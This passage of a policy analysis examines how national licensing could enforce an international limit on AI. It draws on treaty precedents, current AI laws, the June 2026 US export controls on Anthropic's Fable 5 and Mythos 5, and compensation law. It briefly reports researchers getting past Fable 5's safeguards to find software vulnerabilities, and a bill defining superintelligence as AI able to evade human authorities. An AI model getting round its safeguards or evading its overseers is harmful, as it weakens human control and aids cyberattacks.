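The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows most clearly how a treaty limit reaches a named company. It restricts how much each country may produce and consume of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and of similar gases. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports. Gases do different amounts of damage, so the limits apply to a weighted total:

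weighted total = sum of (tonnes of each gas × its ozone-depleting potential)

CFC-11 has an ozone-depletion potential of 1, and the fire-extinguishing gas halon 1301 has one of 10. Developed countries first had to freeze their CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut them by 75 percent by 1994 and stop by 1996, apart from a few essential uses. Developing countries had until 2010 to stop, and a fund financed by richer countries helped them switch.

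In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divided the national limit among the companies that had made or imported the gases in 1986. Title VI of the Clean Air Act, added in 1990, put the system on a firmer footing. A company's allowance for a year was

allowance = its 1986 quantity × the percentage allowed that year

The chemical company DuPont, for example, had a baseline of about 33,800 tonnes of CFC-11. In 1994 it could make 25 percent of that, or about 8,500 tonnes, and in 1996 its ordinary allowance fell to zero. A company used one production allowance and one consumption allowance for each kilogram it produced, while an importer needed only a consumption allowance. Companies could sell allowances to each other, but the seller lost an extra 1 percent of the amount sold, so each trade slightly reduced the national total. The EPA treated every kilogram above a company's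 allowance as a separate violation.

The companies kept their factories and owned the gas they had made, but they lost the right to make more. They could bear the losses partly because several of them also sold replacements for the gas. An AI company has no similar substitute to sell in place of a more capable model, although it can earn money by finding new uses for its existing models.

Countries have since phased out about 99 percent of the substances covered by the Protocol. Its scientific advisers expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by around 2040. Of the five regimes, the Protocol provides the best evidence that national licences can hold private firms to a shrinking international limit.

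The Protocol also survived a large violation. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by some 13,000 tonnes a year since about 2012, although no country was reporting new production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced about half or more of the increase to eastern China, where factories were using the banned gas to make insulating foam. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply. The violation could be detected without searching factories because CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere, where any country can measure it.

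Trade restrictions on countries outside the Montreal Protocol also helped. Article 4 bans trade with them in the controlled gases, and members extended the ban to products that contain the gases, such as refrigerators. Members also considered banning goods made with the gases that no longer contained them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose for goods made with uncertified AI would face the same difficulty.

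### The five regimes compared

| Regime | What is limited | Who owns it | Who licenses | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer space | National claims to territory; no quantity | Nobody owns the Moon; some states let firms own what they extract | National governments | No commercial mining; legality still in dispute |
| Deep seabed | Access to areas; governments dropped a production cap in 1994 | Nobody owns the seabed; contractors own what they lawfully recover | The ISA, with a sponsoring state; NOAA for American firms | No commercial mining; rival American applications cover large areas |
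| Narcotic drugs | Annual supply in each country | Private firms; state agencies buy raw opium | National governments, within internationally reviewed estimates | Little diversion from legal international trade; US quotas rose during the opioid crisis |
| Toxic chemicals | Weapons, and small quantities of Schedule 1 chemicals | Private firms | National governments, with international inspection | Members destroyed 72,304 tonnes of declared weapons; Syria broke the ban |
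| Ozone-depleting gases | Yearly production and consumption, falling to almost nothing | Private firms | National governments | About 99 percent phased out; scientists detected illegal CFC-11 |

Where states agreed on a numerical limit and most of the world joined, licensed firms have generally stayed within it. The failures came from governments that set the limit too high, states that broke their own promises, and producers who never applied for a licence, and rarely from private ownership. The space and seabed regimes provide weaker evidence, because high costs have so far kept companies from mining enough to need a limit.

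### What could carry over to AI

Allowances like those under the Montreal Protocol would suit a limit on chip production better than a compute cap. A production limit is a total, so one company's share reduces what is left for the others. Few companies make advanced chips, as was true of CFCs. Regulators could also weight chips as the Protocol weights gases, by counting each one in H100-equivalents. Dividing the total among companies raises separate questions of fairness and property.

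A compute cap applies to each training run separately, so companies can train any number of models just below it. The cap is therefore closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention's 10-kilogram limit on each laboratory. But the convention also limits each country to a total of one tonne, and the compute caps proposed so far have no equivalent. A treaty meant to limit the number of powerful models, as well as their size, would have to add a total of this kind.

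The chemical thresholds are also a possible model for supervising chips that companies mainly use for harmless work. Phosgene plants can keep operating because the convention requires more information as quantities grow but restricts very little until the purpose looks suspicious. This works less well for computing, since a large data centre can switch from serving customers to forbidden training within hours.

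A two-thirds vote of the Montreal Protocol's members, including majorities of both developed and developing countries, can tighten the limits on gases the treaty already covers. The change normally binds every member six months after formal notification, without a new round of ratification. The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists have changed more slowly. After an attack with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, members took until June 2020 to add Novichoks to Schedule 1. If the computation needed for a given AI ability falls by a factor of three each year, it would fall about twelvefold in that time. An AI treaty would need a procedure at least as fast as the Montreal Protocol's.

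Space law is a less useful precedent because the Outer Space Treaty sets no quantitative limit on firms, so decades of satellite licensing do not show that national licences can enforce a capability limit. Article VI of the treaty is still a good model for a duty to authorise and supervise private firms, and a state could adopt it for AI almost word for word.

Under seabed law, states do not recognise a company's title to nodules it mines without permission, which makes them harder to sell. Applying the same rule to an illegally trained model could backfire, because the company would lose its legal protection against copying and more people might end up with the weights. States would do better to ban possession of such a model, though the ban would have little effect once the weights were public.

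All five regimes deal with physical things. A kilogram of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever holds it, and it has to be replaced once it is used, so a production quota also limits use. Model weights aren't used up, so an AI regulator would have to keep supervising their use after production. It would also lack the kind of evidence that exposed the CFC-11 factories. A secret training run may draw a noticeable amount of power, but it leaves nothing in the air that a neighbouring country could measure.

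The American seabed applications show most directly how a country outside a treaty can undermine its licensing system. The ISA has 172 members, yet one country outside it with its own companies, technology and domestic market can offer a competing licence. The United States and China each have more of these advantages in AI than any country has in seabed mining. If either stayed out of an AI agreement, its government could license its firms to exceed the international limit, so they would not need to evade it.

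## National AI laws that could carry a licence

A government that joined an AI treaty would need a domestic law before it could grant or refuse licences. Some already have laws on advanced AI that could serve as a starting point, though most of these require developers to disclose information and few require them to get permission. The closest thing so far to a licence for an AI model came from export-control law, which the US government applied to two Anthropic models for 18 days in June 2026.

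### What a licensing statute has to contain

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) is an early outline of a licensing system for the United States. It divides the work on a frontier model into three stages, each of which could have its own licence: setting up the hardware, training the model and deploying it. Microsoft, for example, would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Alternatively, a government could require a licence only for deployment and refuse it if the developer had trained the model carelessly.

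Smith warns against regulating only deployment, because a foreign government could steal a model from a badly secured data centre during training. Under a capability limit, another reason to license training is that the treaty is meant to stop certain models from existing at all.

Smith would make licences conditional on information security, on tests during and after training, and on monitoring once customers are using the model. He considers the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency as possible regulators. Commerce runs export controls, while Energy has national laboratories, supercomputers and long experience with nuclear secrets. The regulator would need its own machine-learning experts and computing power, and would have to react quickly.

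His outline is for a purely domestic system. A statute that carried out a treaty would need:

- a trigger that tells a firm in advance when it needs permission, such as a planned amount of computation
- an authority that can refuse
- conditions on security, testing and reporting
- a right of entry for inspectors from the treaty body or from other member states
- control over transfers of chips and weights, including remote access
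- a way to suspend a licence quickly, with a chance to appeal
- penalties that deter a company with billions to gain

Carpenter (2024) doubts that approval of the kind used for medicines suits frontier AI, partly because the product is hard to define. A drug regulator approves one molecule, but developers keep changing a model through post-training and new tools, so the authority would have to decide when it had become a different model. This matters less for a licence to train, because a training run has a start date, a location and a planned size. Carpenter also points to deep uncertainty about the harms, which applies to both model approval and training licences.

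### What current laws require

The table sets the main laws on advanced AI against the most important items on the list.

| Law | When it applies | Permission before training | Permission before release | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP for the strictest duties | No, but the developer must notify the Commission | No | Withdrawal or recall; fines up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
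| California | Above 10^26 FLOP | No | No, but the developer must publish a report | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Above 10^26 FLOP | No, but large developers must register | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| China | Services to the public that could influence opinion | No | Yes, in practice | Suspension of the service; fines |

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, but does not have to wait for approval.

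The Commission's stronger powers come later. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the source code. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to €1.5 billion if its yearly turnover is €50 billion.

European law therefore already includes something close to a power to suspend a licence, although it has no licensing system. The Commission can also keep up with technical change by revising the computation threshold without new legislation, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. But the act does not apply to research and development before a model goes on the market, or to AI used only for military or national-security purposes. A company that trained a very capable model and never offered it in Europe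 would probably have no duties under the act. The threshold is also too high for some of the proposed treaties. The MIRI draft, for example, would ban new models above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the amount at which developers must now notify the Commission.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

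Neither state can refuse permission for a training run. The fines are also small, since $1 million is less than 1 percent of the estimated cost of a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to be able to shut their models down.

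China comes closest to requiring permission. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. This is legally a filing rather than a licence, but in practice the Cyberspace Administration of China and its provincial offices examine the application, and the company cannot open the service until they accept it. Applicants test their models against a national standard that lists 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable.

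Chinese officials therefore have experience testing models and holding back their release. However, the tests mainly cover what a chatbot says, including about politics, and focus much less on whether it could, for example, hack a bank. The measures also exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so a laboratory could train a model of any size for its own use without filing anything.

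### The weights rule of January 2025

None of these laws licenses the transfer of model weights. The US government tried to do so with the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that the rule added a new entry, 4E091, to the export-control list for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. American export controls had not covered model weights before, and the rule left out open weights.

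Accounts of what happened next differ. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the Commerce Department announced that month that it would rescind the rule. In June 2026, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described it as a rule the government had chosen not to enforce. The law firm Holland & Knight's account of the November 2026 chip rule, which formally removed the control on weights, resolves most of the difference. The control stayed in the regulations for about 18 months after the government gave it up, and it was never tested in practice.

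### The licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used older and more general export powers to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic had released on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected partners working on cyber defence. After the release, researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

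Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter on 12 June. Such a letter requires one company to get a licence for a particular export and takes effect without public consultation. The department had often used these letters for chips and chip-making equipment bound for China.

According to Mayer Brown, the letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A section of the export regulations also lets it require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The letter's licence requirement applied worldwide, which Mayer Brown considers unprecedented on these grounds.

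Anthropic needed the licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the requirement for an "individually-validated license" and reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered access by any foreign person, anywhere in the world. Foreign persons are companies incorporated abroad and people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents. The requirement therefore covered both a bank in London and an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco on a work visa.

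HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a narrow weakness of this kind was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

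The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The licence requirement for Fable 5 remained until 30 June, when he withdrew the controls on both models. Public access returned on 1 July.

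In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for present and future models, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the licence requirement, without setting criteria for doing so or promising notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Ten days before the first letter, President Trump signed an executive order under which developers could voluntarily show the government certain models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Spencer Fane argues that letters backed by criminal penalties make the voluntary system compulsory in practice. That fairly describes what happened to Anthropic, and other developers had reason to take note. At about the same time, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners,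 at the government's request.

### Whether using a model is an export

The June letter may have gone beyond what the law allows. Customers of Fable 5 never received the weights; they sent questions over the internet, and Anthropic's computers sent back answers. Mayer Brown notes that three Commerce Department advisory opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014) had said that remote access to software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code.

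The department could reply that distillation makes giving access almost the same as handing over the technology. This is unconvincing, according to Harvard Law Review, because the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from the program to its source code.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests a narrower theory, that an answer explaining how to carry out a cyberattack might itself be controlled technology, since the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items. The theory would support a licence for dangerous answers. It would support a ban on all foreign use only if the model's safeguards failed to block those answers, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they did.

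Congress seems to have thought that remote access needed a new law. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote use of controlled American technology. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, challenged the June letter in court on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later, so the judges may never have to decide whether access is an export.

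The November rule on chips restricts remote use by Chinese companies through conditions on chips, which export law clearly covers, so it does not settle the question either.

### What the June licence could control

The letter showed that a government can take a hosted model out of use within hours if the developer still controls the weights. Rozenshtein explains that a licence for the weights alone would not have affected ordinary users, who never receive them. It would mainly have kept foreign employees away from the model, including some who might have been needed to fix the problem. An authority that wants to control a hosted model must therefore license access as well as the weights.

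Licensing access by nationality is hard when a company does not know its customers' nationality. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy so that it could collect this information. Under a capability limit, the regulator could avoid the difficulty by deciding whether the company may run the model, regardless of its customers' nationality.

The licence did less to control the ability that had worried the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models the company tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and David Sacks gave a much more alarming account, in which the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives said in an open letter that the government had overstated the threat.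 If they and Anthropic were right, the licence closed one company's service while the same ability remained available elsewhere. A treaty would need a rule covering every model above a stated level of capability, including those from other countries.

The letter led Anthropic to add a classifier that, by the company's account, blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. A licensing authority could require such changes as a condition of release. It would still have no control over training, because the export licence left Anthropic free to build a larger model the next day.

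According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the episode also led the French president to warn that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. They compare this with satellite navigation, where Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own systems because the United States could deny them GPS. If licences depend on one government's discretion, other countries have a reason to develop their own frontier models, which would make a common limit harder to enforce.

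### Bills to ban superintelligence

Legislators in Britain and the United States have proposed more direct limits. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted, on 8 September 2026. It would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage British security because it can get around, replace or disable the human authorities responsible.

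This definition depends on what a finished model can do, so a regulator could not apply it to a training run in advance. The more practical part of the bill would require the government to monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could help somebody build superintelligence. The government could do this by licensing large clusters or training runs, and firms could continue with other kinds of AI. The bill also calls on Britain to work for an international ban.

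More than 70 members of the two houses asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gives 13 November as the date of the bill's second reading, the first full debate. Bills from individual members rarely become law, and the article says this one is unlikely to get much further without the government's backing.

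In the United States, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would come closest to a licensing law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems.

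The new department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a court could dissolve a company that broke the rules, a much stronger deterrent than California's fines. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls against development elsewhere.

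Private firms would keep the rest of the industry, but how much they keep depends on how superintelligence is defined. MeriTalk quotes a summary that includes any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor might argue that some models already on sale fit this description. The Los Angeles Times, by contrast, describes systems that exceed human ability. The difference between "match" and "exceed" could decide whether a company has to apply for approval or destroy its product.

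The Los Angeles Times wrote that the bill had little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. Like the remote-access bill, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

ControlAI has drafted a law for the United States and shared it with members of both parties. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti says the draft would ban superintelligence and let other AI development continue, including for defence. He wants strong countries to make bilateral agreements and verify them through their control of the chip supply. He does not want a global regulator, and his description of the draft does not mention licences. ControlAI had earlier recommended three levels of licence for frontier models above set computation thresholds. A simple ban may be easier to get through Congress, but officials would still need to decide which training runs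 it covers, and a licence is the usual way to do that.

### The missing legal pieces

The largest gap in the European, Californian and Chinese rules is that none requires a company to get permission before training. A company can start a training run of any size, so none of these rules could enforce a compute cap today. Belfield lists pre-approvals among the possible next steps for national rules, alongside risk assessments and reports on data-centre use. The European Union's rules would need the least change, because developers already have to report large models. An amendment could require them to report before training starts and wait for approval. In the United States, a 2024 memorandum, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, concluded that a full licensing system would almost certainly need a new law, though the president could achieve some of its aims with export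 controls and the Defense Production Act.

Foreign inspection would need its own legal basis. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. If Congress put model weights or training code back under export control, letting a Chinese inspector examine them in a Texas data centre would count as an export to China, and the company might break the law by cooperating with the treaty. The statute would have to exempt the inspectors and specify what they may copy or take home. In Europe, the Commission could possibly admit foreign inspectors under its power to appoint independent experts, but the AI Act was not written for inspectors who work for a rival government.

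The laws also omit military projects. A state could pass a strict licensing law for companies and then train a forbidden model in a defence laboratory. The treaty could forbid this, but national law would also have to give somebody the authority to inspect the government's own data centres.

A state could show that it can fill these gaps before any treaty takes effect. A court ruling on a suspended licence would be good evidence, particularly if the company was important at home and the government had given its reasons. In Europe, the equivalent would be a large developer obeying a Commission order to withdraw a model. China could extend its filing system to large training runs and apply it to state-backed laboratories. The United States could give its testing body a budget closer to that of its British counterpart, perhaps from fees paid by developers, as ControlAI has proposed. Any of these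 governments could also invite foreign inspectors to observe one licensed run from start to finish, and find out whether its secrecy, export and trade-secret laws let them see enough to tell whether the company had stayed below the limit.

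## Property rights, compensation and the sharing-out of licences

Any capability limit would reduce what some owners can do with their property, and they would ask the state to pay for the loss. Whether the state has to pay depends on what the law counts as property, and on whether the state seizes an asset, restricts its use or destroys it. If the limit makes permissions scarce, somebody has to decide which firms and countries get them.

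### Title to chips and weights

Chips cause few difficulties over ownership because they are ordinary goods, and whoever buys them gets title. Lenders may also have a claim. The cloud company CoreWeave, for example, has borrowed billions of dollars against its Nvidia chips, so a rule that made chips less valuable would also hurt its creditors.

Model weights are harder to classify. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, explains that no single right covers a whole AI system. Copyright can protect the code, patents can protect some methods, and trade-secret law can protect the weights, data and prompts.

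Trade-secret law gives model weights their strongest protection. In the United States, a trade secret must be valuable because others do not know it and cannot easily discover it, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. According to Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context*, the weights of frontier models easily meet this test. But the protection does not stop a competitor from independently training a similar model, and it ends once the weights become public, including when the developer publishes them.

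Copyright in model weights is doubtful because a computer calculates them, and American copyright requires a human author. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that there is no settled precedent, but considers protection unlikely. This weakens the licences attached to open models, since open-source licences are basically copyright licences. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) also questions the contracts that AI companies ask users to accept. Users regularly break these terms, which often forbid them to build competing models.

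European law has a similar gap. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* argues that each weight is a number with a technical function, which leaves no room for creative expression. It instead suggests the European Union's database right, which protects substantial investment in a collection of data. However, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2004 that money spent creating data does not count towards this right, and a developer creates its weights by training.

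Copyright holders may also have claims on a model. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that if somebody can extract a memorised text from a model, the weights must encode that text in some form. Courts disagree about whether this makes the weights a copy. In November 2025, the High Court in London found that an image model did not store copies of the pictures used to train it. A week later, a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics. American courts can order the destruction of illegal copies, so a developer could lose its weights without compensation even if states never agreed on a limit.

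### The UK's Digital Assets Act

English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property. Things in possession are physical objects, such as a bag of gold. Things in action are rights a person can enforce in court, such as a debt. A judge said in 1885 that there was no third kind, which left bitcoin without an obvious category.

The *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, which took effect that December, removes this obstacle by allowing a thing to be the object of property rights even if it belongs to neither category. It does not list the assets that qualify, so the courts have to decide.

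The Law Commission, which drafted the reform, expected an asset to qualify only if it exists independently of any legal claim to it and is "rivalrous", meaning that one person's use prevents others from making equal use of it at the same time. Pinsent Masons reports that the Commission thought information fails this test, and that digital files fail for the same reasons. Wiggin's *Let's make it official* also lists digital files among the assets that would not qualify.

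The act therefore probably does not cover model weights, because two companies can run the same weights at once. English courts protect secret weights mainly by enforcing duties of confidence. If a registry let only one holder run each copy of a model, the right to run that copy might resemble a crypto-token, which nobody can spend twice, but the file itself would still be information.

A licence to train or run a model is more likely to count as property than the model itself. The Law Commission's *Digital assets as personal property* (2024) notes that courts have treated milk quotas, carbon allowances, export quotas and waste-management licences as property. A British company might therefore own its licence even if it does not, strictly speaking, own the model. If the company went bankrupt, its creditors could try to sell the licence. The company could also argue that a regulator who withdrew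 the licence was taking its property.

Legislators can reduce this risk when they write the statute. The 1990 American law that created tradable permits for sulphur dioxide says that a permit "does not constitute a property right". An AI statute could say the same about licences, so that a regulator could suspend a dangerous model without first working out what the licence was worth.

### When the US government has to pay

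The Takings Clause of the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In their notes on moving chips into monitored facilities, Scher and colleagues present the clause as a power the United States could use to carry out their plan, but the duty to pay would also make parts of the plan more expensive. A treaty would not remove that duty, since the Supreme Court's leading opinion in Reid v. Covert (1957) says that no treaty can free the government from the Constitution.

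Four Supreme Court cases show roughly how far the duty extends.

In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the government had ordered raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47 percent in one year, to keep prices up. The court held that this was a taking, because the government's duty to pay for property it takes covers goods as well as land. It accepted that a limit on production might have cost the growers just as much. But such a limit regulates property rather than seizing it, so the government has to pay much less often.

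Andrus v. Allard (1979) concerned traders who owned old Native American objects decorated with eagle feathers. A new law banned the sale of such objects, including those made before the ban. The court awarded the traders no compensation, because they could still keep the objects, give them away or charge people to see them. It said that losing one of the rights that make up ownership was not a taking.

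Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984) concerned secret test data that a pesticide maker had given the government to get permission to sell its products. The court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause, and that disclosure destroys them because their value lies in the right to exclude others. Whether Monsanto could claim depended on when it had submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law had promised confidentiality, so using or disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. After 1978 the company knew that the government might disclose its data, and had accepted this as a condition of getting a permit.

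For most other restrictions, courts use the test from Penn Central v. New York City (1978). They consider the owner's economic loss, its reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. In that case, the city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. The owner lost, partly because it could still run the station at a profit.

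### Moving chips, limiting training and deleting weights

If the government moved chips to a monitored site and took title to them, it would have to pay their market value under Horne. The MIRI draft would let owners keep title to their chips and the income from them, so their main loss would be the cost of the move, and a court would probably apply the Penn Central test. The case for compensation would be stronger if the government held the chips itself, or if owners could no longer use them as before.

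Inspections at the new site would not normally give rise to a separate claim for compensation. In Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land, but it exempted ordinary health and safety inspections. An American inspector in a data centre fits that exemption fairly well, but no court has decided whether a Chinese inspector would.

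The government would probably not owe compensation for banning large training runs. The owner of a cluster would lose one use of it but could still use it to serve customers. In 1979 the US Supreme Court found no taking when federal law stopped traders from selling artifacts made with protected birds' feathers, which they could still keep. Firms might argue that they had built their clusters mainly for training, and that the government had encouraged them. But a company that has publicly called for limits on AI would find it hard to show that it never expected any. The claim would be weaker still if the ban were temporary, since the Court held in 2002 that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

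An order to delete weights would be the hardest case. The company would lose the whole asset, and Monsanto suggests that secret weights count as property. But the Supreme Court said in Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council (1992) that owners of personal property should expect that new regulation may make it worthless. In Miller v. Schoene (1928), it let Virginia, without paying for their value, cut down healthy-looking cedar trees that carried a disease of apple trees. The government would have a good chance of winning if it could show that a model was dangerous. Its case would be weaker if it ordered the deletion of every model above 10^24 FLOP, because many of those models are probably harmless.

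American regulators have ordered companies to delete models before. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo-storage company Everalbum delete face-recognition models trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. But Everalbum had allegedly broken the law and accepted the order in a settlement, so the case is a poor guide to compensation for having to delete a lawful model.

Disclosing a model could harm its developer almost as much as deleting it. Article X of the MIRI draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, including any copies of partly trained models, unfiltered to the United States and China, but Article XIII says members will not get access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Scher and colleagues would need to specify which article prevails. If weights reached a competitor through the technical body, the developer would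 have a strong claim under Monsanto.

The government would reply that disclosure is a condition of the licence, as it was for pesticides after 1978. In Horne, however, the court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could exchange for part of the crop, noting that raisins, unlike pesticides, are a healthy snack. The outcome for AI would therefore depend on whether judges see training a frontier model as ordinary business or as a hazardous activity. The evidence that justifies a capability limit would also help the government argue that training is hazardous.

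The timing rule in Monsanto suggests how a legislature could limit compensation. If Congress passed a law now allowing the government to order the deletion of any model above a stated size, companies that trained such models afterwards would have much weaker claims.

### What loses value under a cap

The table shows how a low cap like the MIRI draft's would probably affect the main assets. A higher cap would cause smaller losses.

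| Asset | Likely effect on its value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that serve customers | Small loss, or a gain | Inference continues, and a limit on new chips would make existing ones scarcer |
| Buildings and power supply | Small loss | Any permitted computing can use them |
| Fast connections between chips | Large loss | Training needs them much more than inference does |
| Weights of existing models | Gain at first, loss later | Nobody may train a larger competitor, but the model goes out of date |
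| A half-trained model above the cap | Almost total loss | The developer may not finish it |
| Secret training methods | Large loss | The developer may use only approved techniques in larger runs |
| Chip factories | Loss if states limit production | Part of their capacity would stand idle |

The gains matter because the same companies own several of these assets. A developer barred from training a new model also no longer has to worry that a rival will train a better one. Any compensation should take such gains into account, or the public would pay companies for losses that the cap partly offsets.

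Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it on data centres. If a tenth of that went on equipment useful only for large training runs, a cap could make $40 billion of one year's investment nearly worthless. The tenth is only an illustration, because the companies do not publish separate figures for training and inference.

Chips also lose value quickly regardless of the law, since they typically last only a few years, as Scher and colleagues note. If the $1.6 billion of chips in the 50,000-chip data centre lost their value evenly over five years, an owner given three years' notice of a ban would have only $640 million left to lose. But that notice would also give every developer three years to train the largest model it could. A government that wants to prevent such a race may have to give less notice and pay more compensation.

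A government may also choose to pay when the law does not require it. After a mass shooting in 1996, Australia banned many semi-automatic guns and bought about 650,000 weapons from their owners, which helped persuade people to hand them in. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could similarly buy working chips, offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips to monitored sites, and buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody secretly repairs them. They expect these offers to be most useful for clusters of about 100 chips or fewer. Clusters that small are also the hardest for the authorities to find, so compensating their owners is partly a way of locating the chips.

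### Claims by foreign investors

A foreign company may be able to bypass the national courts and take the government to international arbitration. Thousands of investment treaties allow this if the government expropriates the company's property or treats the company unfairly. The United States and China have no such treaty with each other, but many smaller countries that host data centres have investment treaties. A company can often invest through a subsidiary in a country whose treaty suits it.

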